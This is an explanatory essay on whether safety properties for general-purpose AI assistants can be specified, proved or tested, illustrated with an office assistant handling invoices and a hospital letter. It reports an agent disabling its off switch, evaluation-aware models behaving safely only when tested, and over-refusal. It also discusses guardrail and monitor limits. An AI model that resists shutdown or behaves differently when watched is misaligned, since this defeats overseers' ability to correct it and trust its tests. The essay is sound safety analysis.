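The rule "Never send private information to someone who should not have it" depends on the task, because who should have the information depends on the context. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) explains this using Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. The theory describes a flow of information by the people involved, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes between them. A flow is appropriate if it fits the norms of the setting in which the person shared the information. In the paper's example, a user tells an assistant about her health to get medical advice, and the assistant later uses that information in an email to a colleague. She shared it freely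 and may have switched on the memory feature, but she did not expect it to appear in a work email.

The owner's assistant may therefore use the consultant's letter in her summary, but not in an email to the supplier or in the security report. Engineers can write this as a general rule that information with a given label goes only to recipients cleared for that label. The rule is the same in all three jobs, and a program can check whether the assistant follows it. But someone has to attach the labels and decide, for example, whether the date of an operation still counts as medical information once it is in a calendar.

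The number of such decisions grows quickly. CIMemories, a benchmark of invented user profiles, pairs personal attributes with tasks such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) explains that each pair has its own label. For example, sharing medical history in a loan application is labeled inappropriate. With 100 attributes, 50 tasks would require 5,000 labels, and a general-purpose system has no final list of tasks. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that even in this benchmark, much of the released data has empty labels and many memories make sense only when read together.

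Models don't reliably make these judgements themselves. *It Takes Two* (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on a growing series of CIMemories tasks. After 48 tasks, the violation rate, which counts every attribute the model has leaked at least once, was about 26 per cent. A new training method kept the rate below 5 per cent, a large improvement but not a guarantee. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) found that AI office assistants with memory also committed more violations with use, even when nobody attacked them, because material from one context contaminated another.

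A flow limit also has to cover every channel. *PiSAs* (2026) tested groups of agents working for several users. With strong privacy instructions, adding a memory reduced inappropriate disclosures in the agents' messages from 9.9 to 6.4 per cent, but the violations moved into the memory. Across all channels, the rate at which information was visible to the wrong parties rose from 15–28 per cent, depending on the instructions, to 36–50 per cent.

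### Limits on the form and content of outputs

Limits on form are the easiest to check. A program can confirm that a summary has at most 200 words, that a report contains no clickable links, or that a payment instruction has an amount in the amount field. These limits can prevent harm when another program reads the output, since a misplaced decimal point or an unexpected command may do damage. They do little for a human reader, because a summary that says "take 50 mg" when the consultant wrote "take 5 mg" has the same form as a correct one.

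People usually care more about content, but a rule against harmful content needs a new interpretation for each task, even if its wording can stay the same. A good security report says which server is badly protected and how an intruder could get in, which helps both the firm's engineer and an intruder. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities to which more than 100 people from 11 countries contributed, gives the example of biology protocols that are useful for both benign and harmful experiments. It lists this dual use of information as one reason developers find it hard to define acceptable behaviour. In the medical summary, the likely harm is a wrong dose or a missing warning rather than misuse.

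Truthfulness keeps its meaning better across tasks, because a false statement is false in any job, but false statements are harder to recognise in some jobs than in others. The owner can check the amount paid against the invoice in seconds, and a careful reader can check the summary against the letter, but an expert may need several days to establish that a server is secure. Moon and Varshney therefore do not count truthfulness among the properties that limits on actions can express.

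### Honesty and accepting correction

Some proposed properties, such as honesty, describe a disposition, meaning how a system tends to behave whatever it is doing. An honest system does not assert what it takes to be false, although it may be mistaken. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, researchers can sometimes tell from a model's internal workings what it assesses to be true. When they cannot, honesty has no operational definition. Researchers can still train for honesty and measure the results, but that is weaker than being able to recognise every violation.

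Corrigibility is the disposition to let an authorised person correct a system or shut it down. It is attractive because engineers would not have to write down all human values first. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) restates five conditions that Soares and colleagues set out in 2015, none of which refers to a particular task. The agent must shut down when asked, not stop people from pressing the off switch, not press the switch itself, ensure that any agents it creates also accept shutdown, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

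Nayebi proves that an agent with a particular kind of goal meets the conditions that apply to a single round of a simple game. The agent sees part of the situation, may send a message, and then either acts, waits for a person's approval, or switches itself off. It maximises a weighted sum, U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, whose parts are as follows:

- U₁, deference, is +1 if the agent waits for approval and −1 if it acts alone or switches itself off.
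- U₂, access to the switch, is 0 if the move leaves the expected chance that the off switch works unchanged, and negative otherwise.
- U₃, truthfulness, is +1 if every sentence that the agent utters follows from the true situation and its observations, and −1 otherwise.
- U₄, caution, is 0 if the move leaves the agent's prospects on a set of other measures unchanged, and negative otherwise.
- U₅, usefulness, is the value of the task itself, and lies between −B and B.

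The weights get smaller down the list, with gaps between them. One condition is α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅, so the agent never gains enough from being useful to make up for acting without approval. Nayebi's first theorem is that, under these conditions, every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, says only true things, has the least impact, and is as useful as those priorities allow.

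An assistant built this way would prepare the £1,800 payment and ask the owner before sending it. It would also ask before making a £2 payment, sending any email, or changing any file, because any action without approval counts as a failure in the proof. The definition of truthfulness also has a gap, since an assistant can fully satisfy it by saying nothing or by giving a summary that leaves out the owner's drug allergy.

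Nayebi proves that a corrigible policy can still do harm on average. To show that people benefit, he assumes a vigilant overseer, meaning one who refuses any action that looks worse than switching off, given what they know. He also assumes that switching off is not harmful on average to begin with. An owner who approves 200 requests a day without reading them is not vigilant, and an owner who can't judge a security report may not be vigilant even if she reads every page.

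A further theorem covers several rounds and imperfect learning. It assumes that the learned scores are wrong by at most ε_model, that the agent's planning falls short of the best by at most ε_ctrl, and that every agent it creates inherits the same values. The agent discounts the future, so that a reward one round later counts for γ times as much. The chance of any failure in T rounds is then at most

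(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model/(1−γ)) × C × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1)),

where C depends on the weights and on γ.

The conditions of this theorem can hold only for an agent that hardly plans ahead. They require three margins between the weights to be larger than 2γ/(1−γ) times the sum α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. One of those margins is at most α₄, while the sum is more than 4α₄, because α₄ is the smallest of the first four weights. So α₄ must be larger than 8α₄γ/(1−γ), which is possible only if γ is below 1/9. The last bracket in the bound also grows more than ninefold with each round, and by the tenth it is above 387 million. The theorem is informative if learning and planning are perfect, because the bound is then zero, but with any realistic error it guarantees almost nothing about a job with ten steps. Nayebi describes the remaining problem as the ordinary one of learning accurate scores, but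 the scores would have to be extremely accurate for this bound to be useful.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) gives an earlier proof that covers a broad range of simplified worlds. It too applies only to worlds that meet a stated constraint, which is about whether the agent can keep its reward function intact.

Shutdown also depends on the task more than its definition suggests, because an engineer has to know the task to say what a safe stop is. The assistant can stop in the middle of a summary without hurting anyone. If it stops halfway through a payment, the money may have left the account while the invoice still shows as unpaid. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that when a system is shut down while driving, something else has to take over.

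### Limits on side effects and on the chance of harm

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, start from the expectation that designers will give an agent a slightly wrong goal. A correction is useless if the agent has already done something irreversible, so they want it to preserve its ability to pursue other goals. The right goal may be among them, or at least depend on similar things. They choose a set of auxiliary goals and define

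PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s).

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in situation s and pursued that goal from then on, and ∅ means doing nothing. R is the reward for the task, λ sets how cautious the agent is, and SCALE(s) is the sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅) over the auxiliary goals. The penalty counts gains as well as losses because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to pursue nearly every goal, and the designers want to discourage that.

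The formula doesn't list any side effects, which makes it attractive for a system with no fixed task. Turner and colleagues tested it in five small grid worlds to see whether the agent would, for example, wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person or disable its off switch. The agent avoided side effects with as few as five randomly generated auxiliary goals. A version that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world passed all five tests.

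The version that learned without such a model disabled the off switch. Its penalty compares taking an action with doing nothing for one step. If the agent could still disable the switch a step later, it loses very little by waiting, so disabling the switch now counts as a small change. The penalty is 1 instead of 1/(1−γ), which is 250 for the γ used in the experiments. Looking further ahead fixes this, but only if the agent can predict the consequences. The choice of comparison also matters. When Turner and colleagues compared the world with one in which the agent had never acted, the agent rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back to be destroyed.

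Paying the invoice is a side effect under this measure, because the firm can no longer spend the money on anything else. Paying the same amount to a fraudster would get about the same penalty. If the assistant emailed the hospital letter to a stranger, its own ability to pursue other goals might hardly change, even though the owner could never take the letter back. A designer could add an auxiliary goal that depends on keeping the letter private, but that would again require labelling information.

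A direct limit on the probability of harm would avoid these oddities. "Take no action with more than a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm" comes close to what people mean by safe, and it doesn't mention a task. But it leaves open what counts as serious harm in each task, and calculating the chance requires a world model, which is an explicit mathematical description of how actions affect the environment.

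### What the easy properties leave out

| Property | Across the three jobs | A harm it would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| No payment above £2,000 without approval | Unchanged | £1,800 paid to a fraudster |
| Outputs follow a set format | Unchanged | A tidy report full of errors |
| Medical information goes only to cleared recipients | Same rule, but needs labels | A wrong dose in the owner's own summary |
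| Statements are true | Same meaning, but the checker needs the facts | An allergy left out of the summary |
| Content is harmless | Changes meaning | Whatever the chosen definition misses |
| The assistant accepts correction and shutdown | Same wording, but a safe stop differs | A bad action that the owner approves |
| Side effects stay small | Same formula, but the result depends on the auxiliary goals | The hospital letter emailed to a stranger |

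The properties that apply unchanged across tasks refer to things that a computer already records, such as amounts, recipients and file formats. A property that covers more of what people mean by "safe" has to refer to meaning, beliefs or consequences, each of which requires some knowledge of the task. Moon and Varshney find a similar trade-off among limits on actions. A short list of specific actions allows a strong guarantee, but if one of the actions is "run any command", the guarantee rules out little.

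How bad this trade-off is depends on which harms an engineer is trying to prevent. Moon and Varshney argue that the most serious failures of AI agents, such as stealing a model's weights or making irreversible payments, require an action that software can block. If they are right, easily stated properties could prevent many of the worst outcomes while missing most of the everyday ones. The argument fits the invoice well but not the medical letter, where the worst outcome may be a single wrong sentence.

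### Harmless steps that add up to harm

Suppose the assistant satisfies every property in the table. It reads in the hospital letter that the owner will have an operation in the second week of March, and marks her as "away" in the office calendar without giving a reason. It pays the invoice and emails the supplier to say that any questions should wait until she is back on the 16th. The security report, which goes to an outside contractor, correctly warns that a junior colleague approves payments alone when the owner is away. Anyone who sees both the email and the report can work out which week the firm is most likely to pay a forged invoice.

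KC and colleagues' definition of compositional privacy harm fits this case quite well. Each step must be lawful in itself and necessary to the result, and the whole chain must carry information out of the setting where the person shared it, with a real effect on that person. In their hypothetical example, a cancer survivor has a legal right not to tell an insurer about a past diagnosis. She once told a chatbot that she feared the cancer would return, and the chatbot later helps her fill in an insurance form. Its draft never mentions cancer but refers to regular hospital visits and a health-related career break, and the insurer's software rates her as a higher risk. A reviewer who looked at any one step would find nothing wrong with it.

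Outside privacy, too, steps or components that are safe individually can be unsafe together. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a convening at Columbia, gives the example of synthesising a drug, where each step may be harmless. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) notes that software engineers have long known that two components can each pass their tests but fail together.

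*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) puts the problem in mathematical form. It starts with the set of things a system can do, adds whatever those abilities jointly make possible, and repeats until nothing new appears. The system is safe if the final set contains nothing forbidden. If abilities u₁ and u₂ make a forbidden outcome f possible only in combination, a system with just one of them is safe, but a system with both is not. In the example, u₁ might be knowing when the owner is away and u₂ knowing who approves payments in her absence.

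Spera admits that the counterexample is deliberately minimal and that the phenomenon is well known in other fields. He has a provisional patent on the method. In 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks, he found that 42.6 per cent included a step that needed several earlier abilities at once, though this figure does not measure how often such combinations cause harm. Computing the final set is fast once someone has listed all the combinations, but anyone is unlikely to have thought of listing the one about the operation and the junior colleague.

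Engineers also can't solve the problem by keeping a list of approved agents. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves this with four agents, α₁, α₂, β₁ and β₂, where α₁ is safe with β₂ and α₂ is safe with β₁, but α₁ is unsafe with β₁. Each agent belongs to a safe pair, so a list that allows every safe pair must include all four agents, and it therefore also allows the unsafe pair. Most of the results about harmful programs that run in pieces also apply to a single agent that handles a chain of requests.

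Some properties do add up predictably. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) describes how two releases of statistics can each pose a low risk to privacy but be catastrophic together. It says that a method of assessing risk composes well if separate analyses are enough to predict an upper limit on the joint risk. Differential privacy is designed to do this. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) compares it to a budget, with each release using up part of a fixed allowance. The cap on the assistant's total daily payments works in much the same way. But differential privacy protects individuals within statistics about many people, so it doesn't suit a summary of one patient's letter, which has to reveal what the letter says about that patient. Nobody has a quantity that could be added up in this way for the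 forged invoice.

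## Do impossibility theorems rule such guarantees out?

Nobody listed the forged invoice as a danger because nobody thought of it. An ideal checker would need no list, because it could read any program and work out whether the program could ever do something forbidden, by any route. Mathematicians have known since the 1950s that no checker can do this correctly for every program, and several preprints from 2026 apply that result to AI. One of them concludes that no system can be both truly general and certifiably safe. Most of the mathematics behind these papers is old and well established, but some of their conclusions don't follow from it.

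### Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine which will happen in every case. Computer scientists call this the halting problem. If a checker could do it, a programmer could write a contrary program that takes the code of any program and runs the checker to predict whether that program would finish when given its own code. The contrary program then does the opposite, looping forever if the checker predicts that the program finishes and stopping if it predicts that the program runs forever. When the contrary program is given its own code, it does the opposite of what the checker predicts for it, so the checker is wrong in that case.

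In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice extended this to almost every question about what programs do. He proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, if the property concerns behaviour rather than text and some programs have it while others lack it. The theorem covers "never pays a stranger", which concerns behaviour, but not "has fewer than 100 lines", which concerns the text and which anyone can check.

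To see why, suppose the office assistant writes small programs, and a perfect safety checker can tell whether any given program will ever make a forbidden payment. Take any program A, with any input, and write a new program B that does two things:

1. Run A on its input in a sealed simulation, so that nothing A does reaches the outside world.
2. If the simulation finishes, make the forbidden payment.

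B makes the payment if and only if A finishes. The checker's verdict on B would therefore reveal whether A finishes, without anyone having to run B. A perfect safety checker would solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist. The same argument applies to deleting a file or any other act.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example that needs no contrary programs. A short program checks each even number from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved the conjecture, so nobody knows whether the program is safe. It passed every test he ran, up to a million steps.

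### Approving programs and filtering outputs

Pérez-Acle's preprint is about a gatekeeper who reads each program that an AI assistant submits and decides whether it may run. He assumes that the programming language can express any computation, that nothing limits time or memory, and that the gatekeeper must back each verdict with finite evidence that a machine can check. Under those assumptions, he asks which verdicts evidence could ever support:

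| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Answer every request eventually | No | No |

Seeing the safe open proves a violation, but a thousand steps without one don't prove that the next step will be safe. Violations of secrecy are harder to prove, because if one version of the report is shorter than the other, the program may have leaked something or may just be slow to finish the shorter one. A request that hasn't been answered yet may still be answered, so the lack of an answer so far doesn't prove a violation either.

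He also shows that every sound rulebook, meaning one that never approves an unsafe program, fails to approve some safe ones. One such program searches for a certificate showing that the rulebook approves it, and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook approved this program, the program would find the certificate and open the safe, making the rulebook unsound. A sound rulebook therefore never approves it, so the search never ends and the program does no harm. The program is only a fixed amount longer than the rulebook's own checking code, so a longer rulebook still omits a safe program of this kind, only a longer one.

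Guardrails, the filters that inspect a model's output before it reaches anyone, have a similar limit. Another preprint, *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026), assumes that a model can produce any finite string and that the policy is a fixed set of forbidden strings. A guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. The paper proves that an exact guard exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether a string is forbidden. Without such an algorithm, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. If it wrongly blocked only finitely many, listing them as exceptions would make it exact.

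An algorithm can check any output against a list of banned phrases, but no algorithm can correctly decide every case under a policy that forbids all false statements of arithmetic and no true ones, or under a policy against programs that would perform a harmful action. This limit also applies when the guard is a language model, since a language model is an algorithm. Amer and colleagues extend the result to messages that lead a reader to do harm, but only for an idealised reader who carries out any encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They note that this is not a theorem about persuading people.

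### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) draws the strongest conclusion of the group in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. His preprint assumes a system that can express any computation and rewrite its own code without restriction. For a fixed system of this type, he argues that no general verifier can be at once infallible, complete (it misses no safe system) and tractable (fast enough to use). This result does not apply to a verifier that may reject safe systems.

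He then considers a rule that turns each version of a system into the next. If the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the next rewrite will leave its safety status unchanged. The proof again applies Rice's theorem, this time to the property "keeps its status when rewritten". He concludes that a lasting certificate is available only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, which he regards as no longer general.

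That last step does not follow, as a small counterexample shows. Suppose each rewrite adds one to whatever number a program displays, and a program must display a number other than 10 to be safe. A program that displays 9 is safe now and unsafe after the next rewrite, so the conditions of the theorem hold, and no algorithm can predict the effect of a rewrite for every program. But a program that starts at 11 will go on to 12, 13 and so on. We can easily prove that it will never display 10, even though it never stops changing.

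Gumbau Mezquita makes a related argument against having one AI system supervise another. A supervisor weaker than the system it watches has blind spots, and a supervisor strong enough to avoid them is subject to the same theorem. This argument has the same gap, because a supervisor only needs to be right about the systems it actually supervises.

### What tests alone cannot settle

Rice's theorem holds even for a checker that can read all the code. An evaluator who can only send prompts and read the replies faces a more basic problem. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, another preprint, Santos-Grueiro (2026) assumes that the evaluator sees behaviour in finitely many situations, that a model can react to clues that it is being tested, and that two possible dispositions behave identically in every tested situation but differ elsewhere. He proves that no test of this kind can tell which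 of the two dispositions the model has.

Given the third assumption, the conclusion follows almost immediately, and he describes it as a conditional result rather than a universal impossibility. The result matters only if such pairs of dispositions are realistic. In his toy example, an agent has to get past lava by a bridge. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails along the bridge, but only half the layouts in real use do. An agent that takes the safe path when it sees guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't will pass every test. He also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to comply when the prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the signal was only implicit. This shows that someone can build such a model on purpose, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

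Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour in tests and in use can differ:

V ≤ √(2 × I)

Here V is the largest difference between tests and real use in the probability of any set of actions, and I measures how much the model's observations reveal about whether it is in a test. If I is 0.005 bits, V is at most 0.1. At 0.5 bits the limit reaches 1, which rules nothing out because V can't exceed 1 anyway. Making tests look like real use therefore helps somewhat, but models already distinguish the two fairly often, so evaluators can't assume that I is small.

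### One program or every program?

Most importantly, Rice's theorem rules out only a checker that works for all programs. It doesn't stop anyone from proving something about one program, as researchers have done for seL4 and the ACAS Xu networks. Such a proof may still be hard to find, as it is for the Goldbach program, and any given system of axioms will leave some true safety claims unprovable.

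Engineers can also choose a program that is easy to check. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting with a finite set of operations that provably preserve the desired property and combining only those. This gives infinitely many provably safe systems but leaves out many others. The paper also proposes that every system should stop after a limited number of steps. A standard neural network already does this, because it performs a fixed amount of arithmetic for each output. But if a programmer puts the network inside an agent that keeps calling it until it meets a goal, the agent may run forever, and the halting problem applies again. The paper suggests adding a counter that forces the agent to stop.

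Gumbau Mezquita objects that this only moves the difficulty. He accepts that checking any fixed, finite system is decidable, but cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide whether a property holds across all finite systems. He is right about the theorem, but a hospital that buys an AI system wants to know about that system and perhaps its next few versions, not every finite machine that could exist.

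The reply is weaker for general-purpose systems, which, unlike autopilots, write programs. A developer who wants to verify one model has one program to check. But the model keeps writing new programs for its users, and a gatekeeper has to judge each one, including any that an attacker has designed to cause trouble. "Every program" therefore describes what the gatekeeper has to judge fairly well.

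### The cost of rejecting safe cases

Despite Rice's theorem, a gatekeeper can admit only safe programs if it sometimes rejects safe ones too. The eBPF verifier, which checks small extension programs before an operating system's kernel runs them, admits only those it can prove safe. Proof-carrying code requires each program to come with a proof that it is safe, so the gatekeeper only has to check the proof.

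Pérez-Acle states the requirement for such a gatekeeper as O ⊆ A ⊆ P, where P is the set of all safe programs, O is the set the gatekeeper must admit, and A is the set it does admit. If some decidable set A lies between O and P, the gatekeeper can always reach a verdict, admit every program in O and never admit an unsafe one. For the office assistant, O might contain a few dozen payment and filing routines with a fixed form.

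How much this gives up depends on the programs and on the rule. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a simple language. His sound methods settled 98.2 per cent of them for the safe-opening rule. For secrecy, they settled only 42.6 per cent of those whose true status he could establish. In another experiment, he tested a crude check on tiny machines that he could also classify exactly. The check accepted only machines with no forbidden operation anywhere. It accepted 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. An exact check was possible here, so the loss comes from the crudeness of this one, but the result suggests that simple checks reject a larger share of safe programs as programs get larger.

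Refusals can also cause harm. Amer and colleagues note that a blocked output may contain a warning or remedy that someone needed. The voice-controlled car that refused to stop is an example. For a general-purpose system, even writing down O is difficult, because the programs a gatekeeper ought to admit depend on what users will want, and nobody has a complete list of that.

Another option is to accept that the guard will occasionally block a permitted output. Amer and colleagues show that for any probability distribution over outputs and any error rate above zero, there is a guard that never passes a forbidden output and blocks a permitted one less often than that rate. The guard passes the permitted strings on a sufficiently long finite list and blocks everything else. But no general method can build this list for every policy.

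In Pérez-Acle's sample of 2.2 million random programs, 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Among the longest programs, watching the first eight steps missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe ones, but watching 128 steps missed none. He concludes that the obstruction comes from adversaries rather than typical programs. But attackers don't choose programs at random, so a low average error is little protection against them. If one use in a hundred is an attack, one attack in ten gets past the guard, and each success costs the firm £1,800, the expected loss from attacks is £1.80 per use, however well the guard does on everyone else.

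### Why a length limit helps so little

Real models produce outputs of limited length, so the assumption that they can produce any string is false. The set of forbidden outputs is therefore finite, and an exact guard exists in principle because it could store the right verdict for each output. But with 100,000 possible tokens (the words or parts of words that a model writes) and 1,000 positions, there are 100,000^1,000 = 10^5,000 possible outputs. A computer that had checked 10^18 of them every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^36.

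Questions that cover a huge number of cases can still be answered. The ACAS Xu proofs covered 2^300 combinations without checking them one at a time, and a filter for banned phrases reads only the output it is given. But an exact guard may need verdicts that nobody knows. The Goldbach program is only a few lines long, well within the length limit. An exact guard that forbids programs that would open the safe must classify it correctly, and nobody yet knows whether it would open the safe. Amer and colleagues prove that for an undecidable policy, no algorithm can take the length limit as input and produce the exact guard.

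Limiting the running time instead would let the gatekeeper settle the Goldbach program by running it until the time was up. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can always do much better. A program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any verdict that arrives before the deadline is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore take about the whole time limit on some programs, and might as well run them in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can do no damage. Limiting memory doesn't solve the gatekeeper's problem either, because a machine with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states.

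### What the theorems exclude

Rice's theorem rules out an automatic checker that always answers and is always right about the behaviour of every program. Amer and colleagues show that no filter can exactly enforce any undecidable policy when a model can produce every finite string. Santos-Grueiro shows that test results alone cannot justify conclusions about untested situations, so anyone drawing them must defend an extra assumption about how the test results relate to those situations.

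Impossibility theorems still allow a proof about one chosen model, a checker that errs on the strict side, a bound on how often something fails, and a monitor that blocks forbidden actions as they are attempted. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can exactly enforce a list of forbidden actions if it sees every action and can block it. Such a monitor makes Program B, which simulates another program and then attempts a forbidden payment, harmless. The monitor blocks the payment if the simulation ever finishes, so nobody has to predict whether the simulation will finish.

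## Can proof or testing bound how often the model itself fails?

The impossibility theorems don't rule out showing that one particular model rarely fails. The simplest way is to run the model many times and count the failures. Software can have a failure rate even though it doesn't wear out. Butler and Finelli (1993) explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a program is either right or wrong about each input, but the outside world determines which inputs arrive, so the failures look random. Language models add a second source of randomness because they normally pick each word at random from a list of weighted options.

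A failure rate measured this way depends on both the program and the inputs it receives. Engineers know roughly what inputs a flight controller will receive, but they mostly don't know this for a general-purpose model.

### What a clean test record is worth

Suppose testers draw n requests at random from an office assistant's normal work, and the assistant handles all of them correctly. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Testers can rule out any p that would make the record too lucky, for example one that gives it a chance below 5 per cent:

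(1 − p)^n < 0.05 whenever p > 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a model completes n trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. "Confidence" here means that testers who always follow this procedure will state a false bound at most one time in twenty. The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, extends the method to records that include failures. A single failure raises the limit from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

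For a target of one failure in a billion hours, the rule requires about 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take 342,000 years with one copy of the system, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. Butler and Finelli of NASA did a similar calculation for a system that fails with probability 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight, or about once in 10¹⁰ hours. Testers would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000, and Butler and Finelli say that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

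Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini published a similar argument the same year. Littlewood later concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be justified scientifically.

Engineers have tried to do better by fixing each bug they find and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this to a program from an earlier experiment, whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed the first six bugs. A flight system that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that level, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

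Their calculation gives a much shorter test time for systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years. An assistant that makes a few payments a day is closer to this case, and its developer can run thousands of copies at once. Running three million simulated payments, enough to bound the failure rate at one in a million, seems feasible.

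But someone also has to determine whether each answer was right, which Butler and Finelli note can take far longer than producing it. A program can compare three million payments with their invoices, but three million summaries of hospital letters are too many to check by hand, so developers often use another language model as the judge. If the judge misses half of the failures at random, the true limit is 6/n instead of 3/n. If it never detects a missing allergy warning, the tests set no limit on how often the model leaves one out.

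### A thousand tasks

A low overall failure rate can hide a high rate on one task. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the overall rate is below about 0.03 per cent. Suppose reading drug doses makes up 0.1 per cent of the assistant's work. If the assistant failed on 30 per cent of those requests and on nothing else, its overall failure rate would be 0.1% × 30% = 0.03%, which the tests can't exclude. The assistant could also fail every time on a task that makes up only 0.03 per cent of its work.

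Looking only at the drug-dose trials hardly helps. About ten of the 10,000 trials would have involved drug doses, and ten trials without a failure only show that the failure rate for that task is below 26 per cent.

Testers could instead bound the failure rate on each task separately. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the model fails at one task less than 0.1 per cent of the time, they need about 3,000 trials without a failure. With 1,000 tasks, they must also allow for the chance that the model passes every trial on at least one task by luck. The usual method divides the permitted 5 per cent chance of error equally among the tasks, which leaves 0.005 per cent for each. Then (1 − 0.001)^n must be at most 0.00005, so n, the number of failure-free trials needed per task, is about 9,900.

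| Tasks, each bounded at 0.1% | Clean trials per task | Clean trials in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 9,900 | 9.9 million |
| 1,000,000 | 16,800 | 16.8 billion |

The number of trials per task grows slowly as tasks are added, so the total is nearly proportional to the number of tasks. Ten million trials may be feasible for a large developer if a computer can judge the results.

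Passing is harder than the table suggests. To have an even chance of getting through 9.9 million trials without a failure, the model would have to fail only about once in 14 million requests, a rate some 14,000 times lower than the 0.1 per cent the testers want to establish. They could allow a few failures, but would then need more trials. They could also assume that similar tasks have similar failure rates and pool the results, which would save a lot of work if the assumption were true. All of these approaches require a list of tasks, which a general-purpose system doesn't have.

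### Changes in use, and attackers

The overall bound of 0.03 per cent holds only for the mix of requests that the testers sampled. Suppose a hospital buys the assistant, and requests about drug doses rise from 0.1 to 10 per cent of the total. If the assistant fails on 30 per cent of those requests and on no others, its overall failure rate rises from 0.03 to 3 per cent, even though the model hasn't changed.

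Testers can allow for moderate shifts in the mix of requests. If no kind of request becomes more than k times as common as it was in testing, the failure rate can grow by at most a factor of k, so the limit becomes 3k/n. To keep the same limit under a shift of up to tenfold, they would need ten times as many clean trials. The bound doesn't cover a kind of request that never appeared in the sampled population, because no finite k applies to it.

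An attacker can shift the mix of requests entirely towards those that cause failures. Suppose one unusual wording makes the assistant pay a fraudster, and it appears in one ordinary request in a million. Ten thousand random tests have a 99 per cent chance of missing it. An attacker who finds it can use it in every request, which raises the failure rate to 100 per cent for those requests. Testers can still sample from a population of attacks, but the resulting bound applies only to attackers who behave like that population.

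All these calculations also assume that the model treats a test like any other request, which is doubtful for models that recognise tests.

### Conformal prediction

Testing measures a model's failure rate without reducing it. Conformal prediction uses test data to set a filter so that the filtered system meets a chosen error rate, however good the underlying model is.

For the hospital letters, the procedure might go like this:

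1. A language model summarises 999 letters as lists of separate claims and gives each claim a confidence score.
2. A doctor marks the false claims.
3. For each letter, the engineer writes down the score of the most confident false claim, or a score below all others if every claim was true.
4. The engineer sorts these 999 numbers and takes the 950th smallest as a threshold.
5. From then on, the software deletes every claim that scores no higher than the threshold.

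The summary of a new letter will then have at least a 95 per cent chance of containing no false claims, provided the letter comes from the same source as the 999. In that case, its worst score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000, so it falls among the lowest 950 at least 95 per cent of the time. When it does, the filter removes every false claim.

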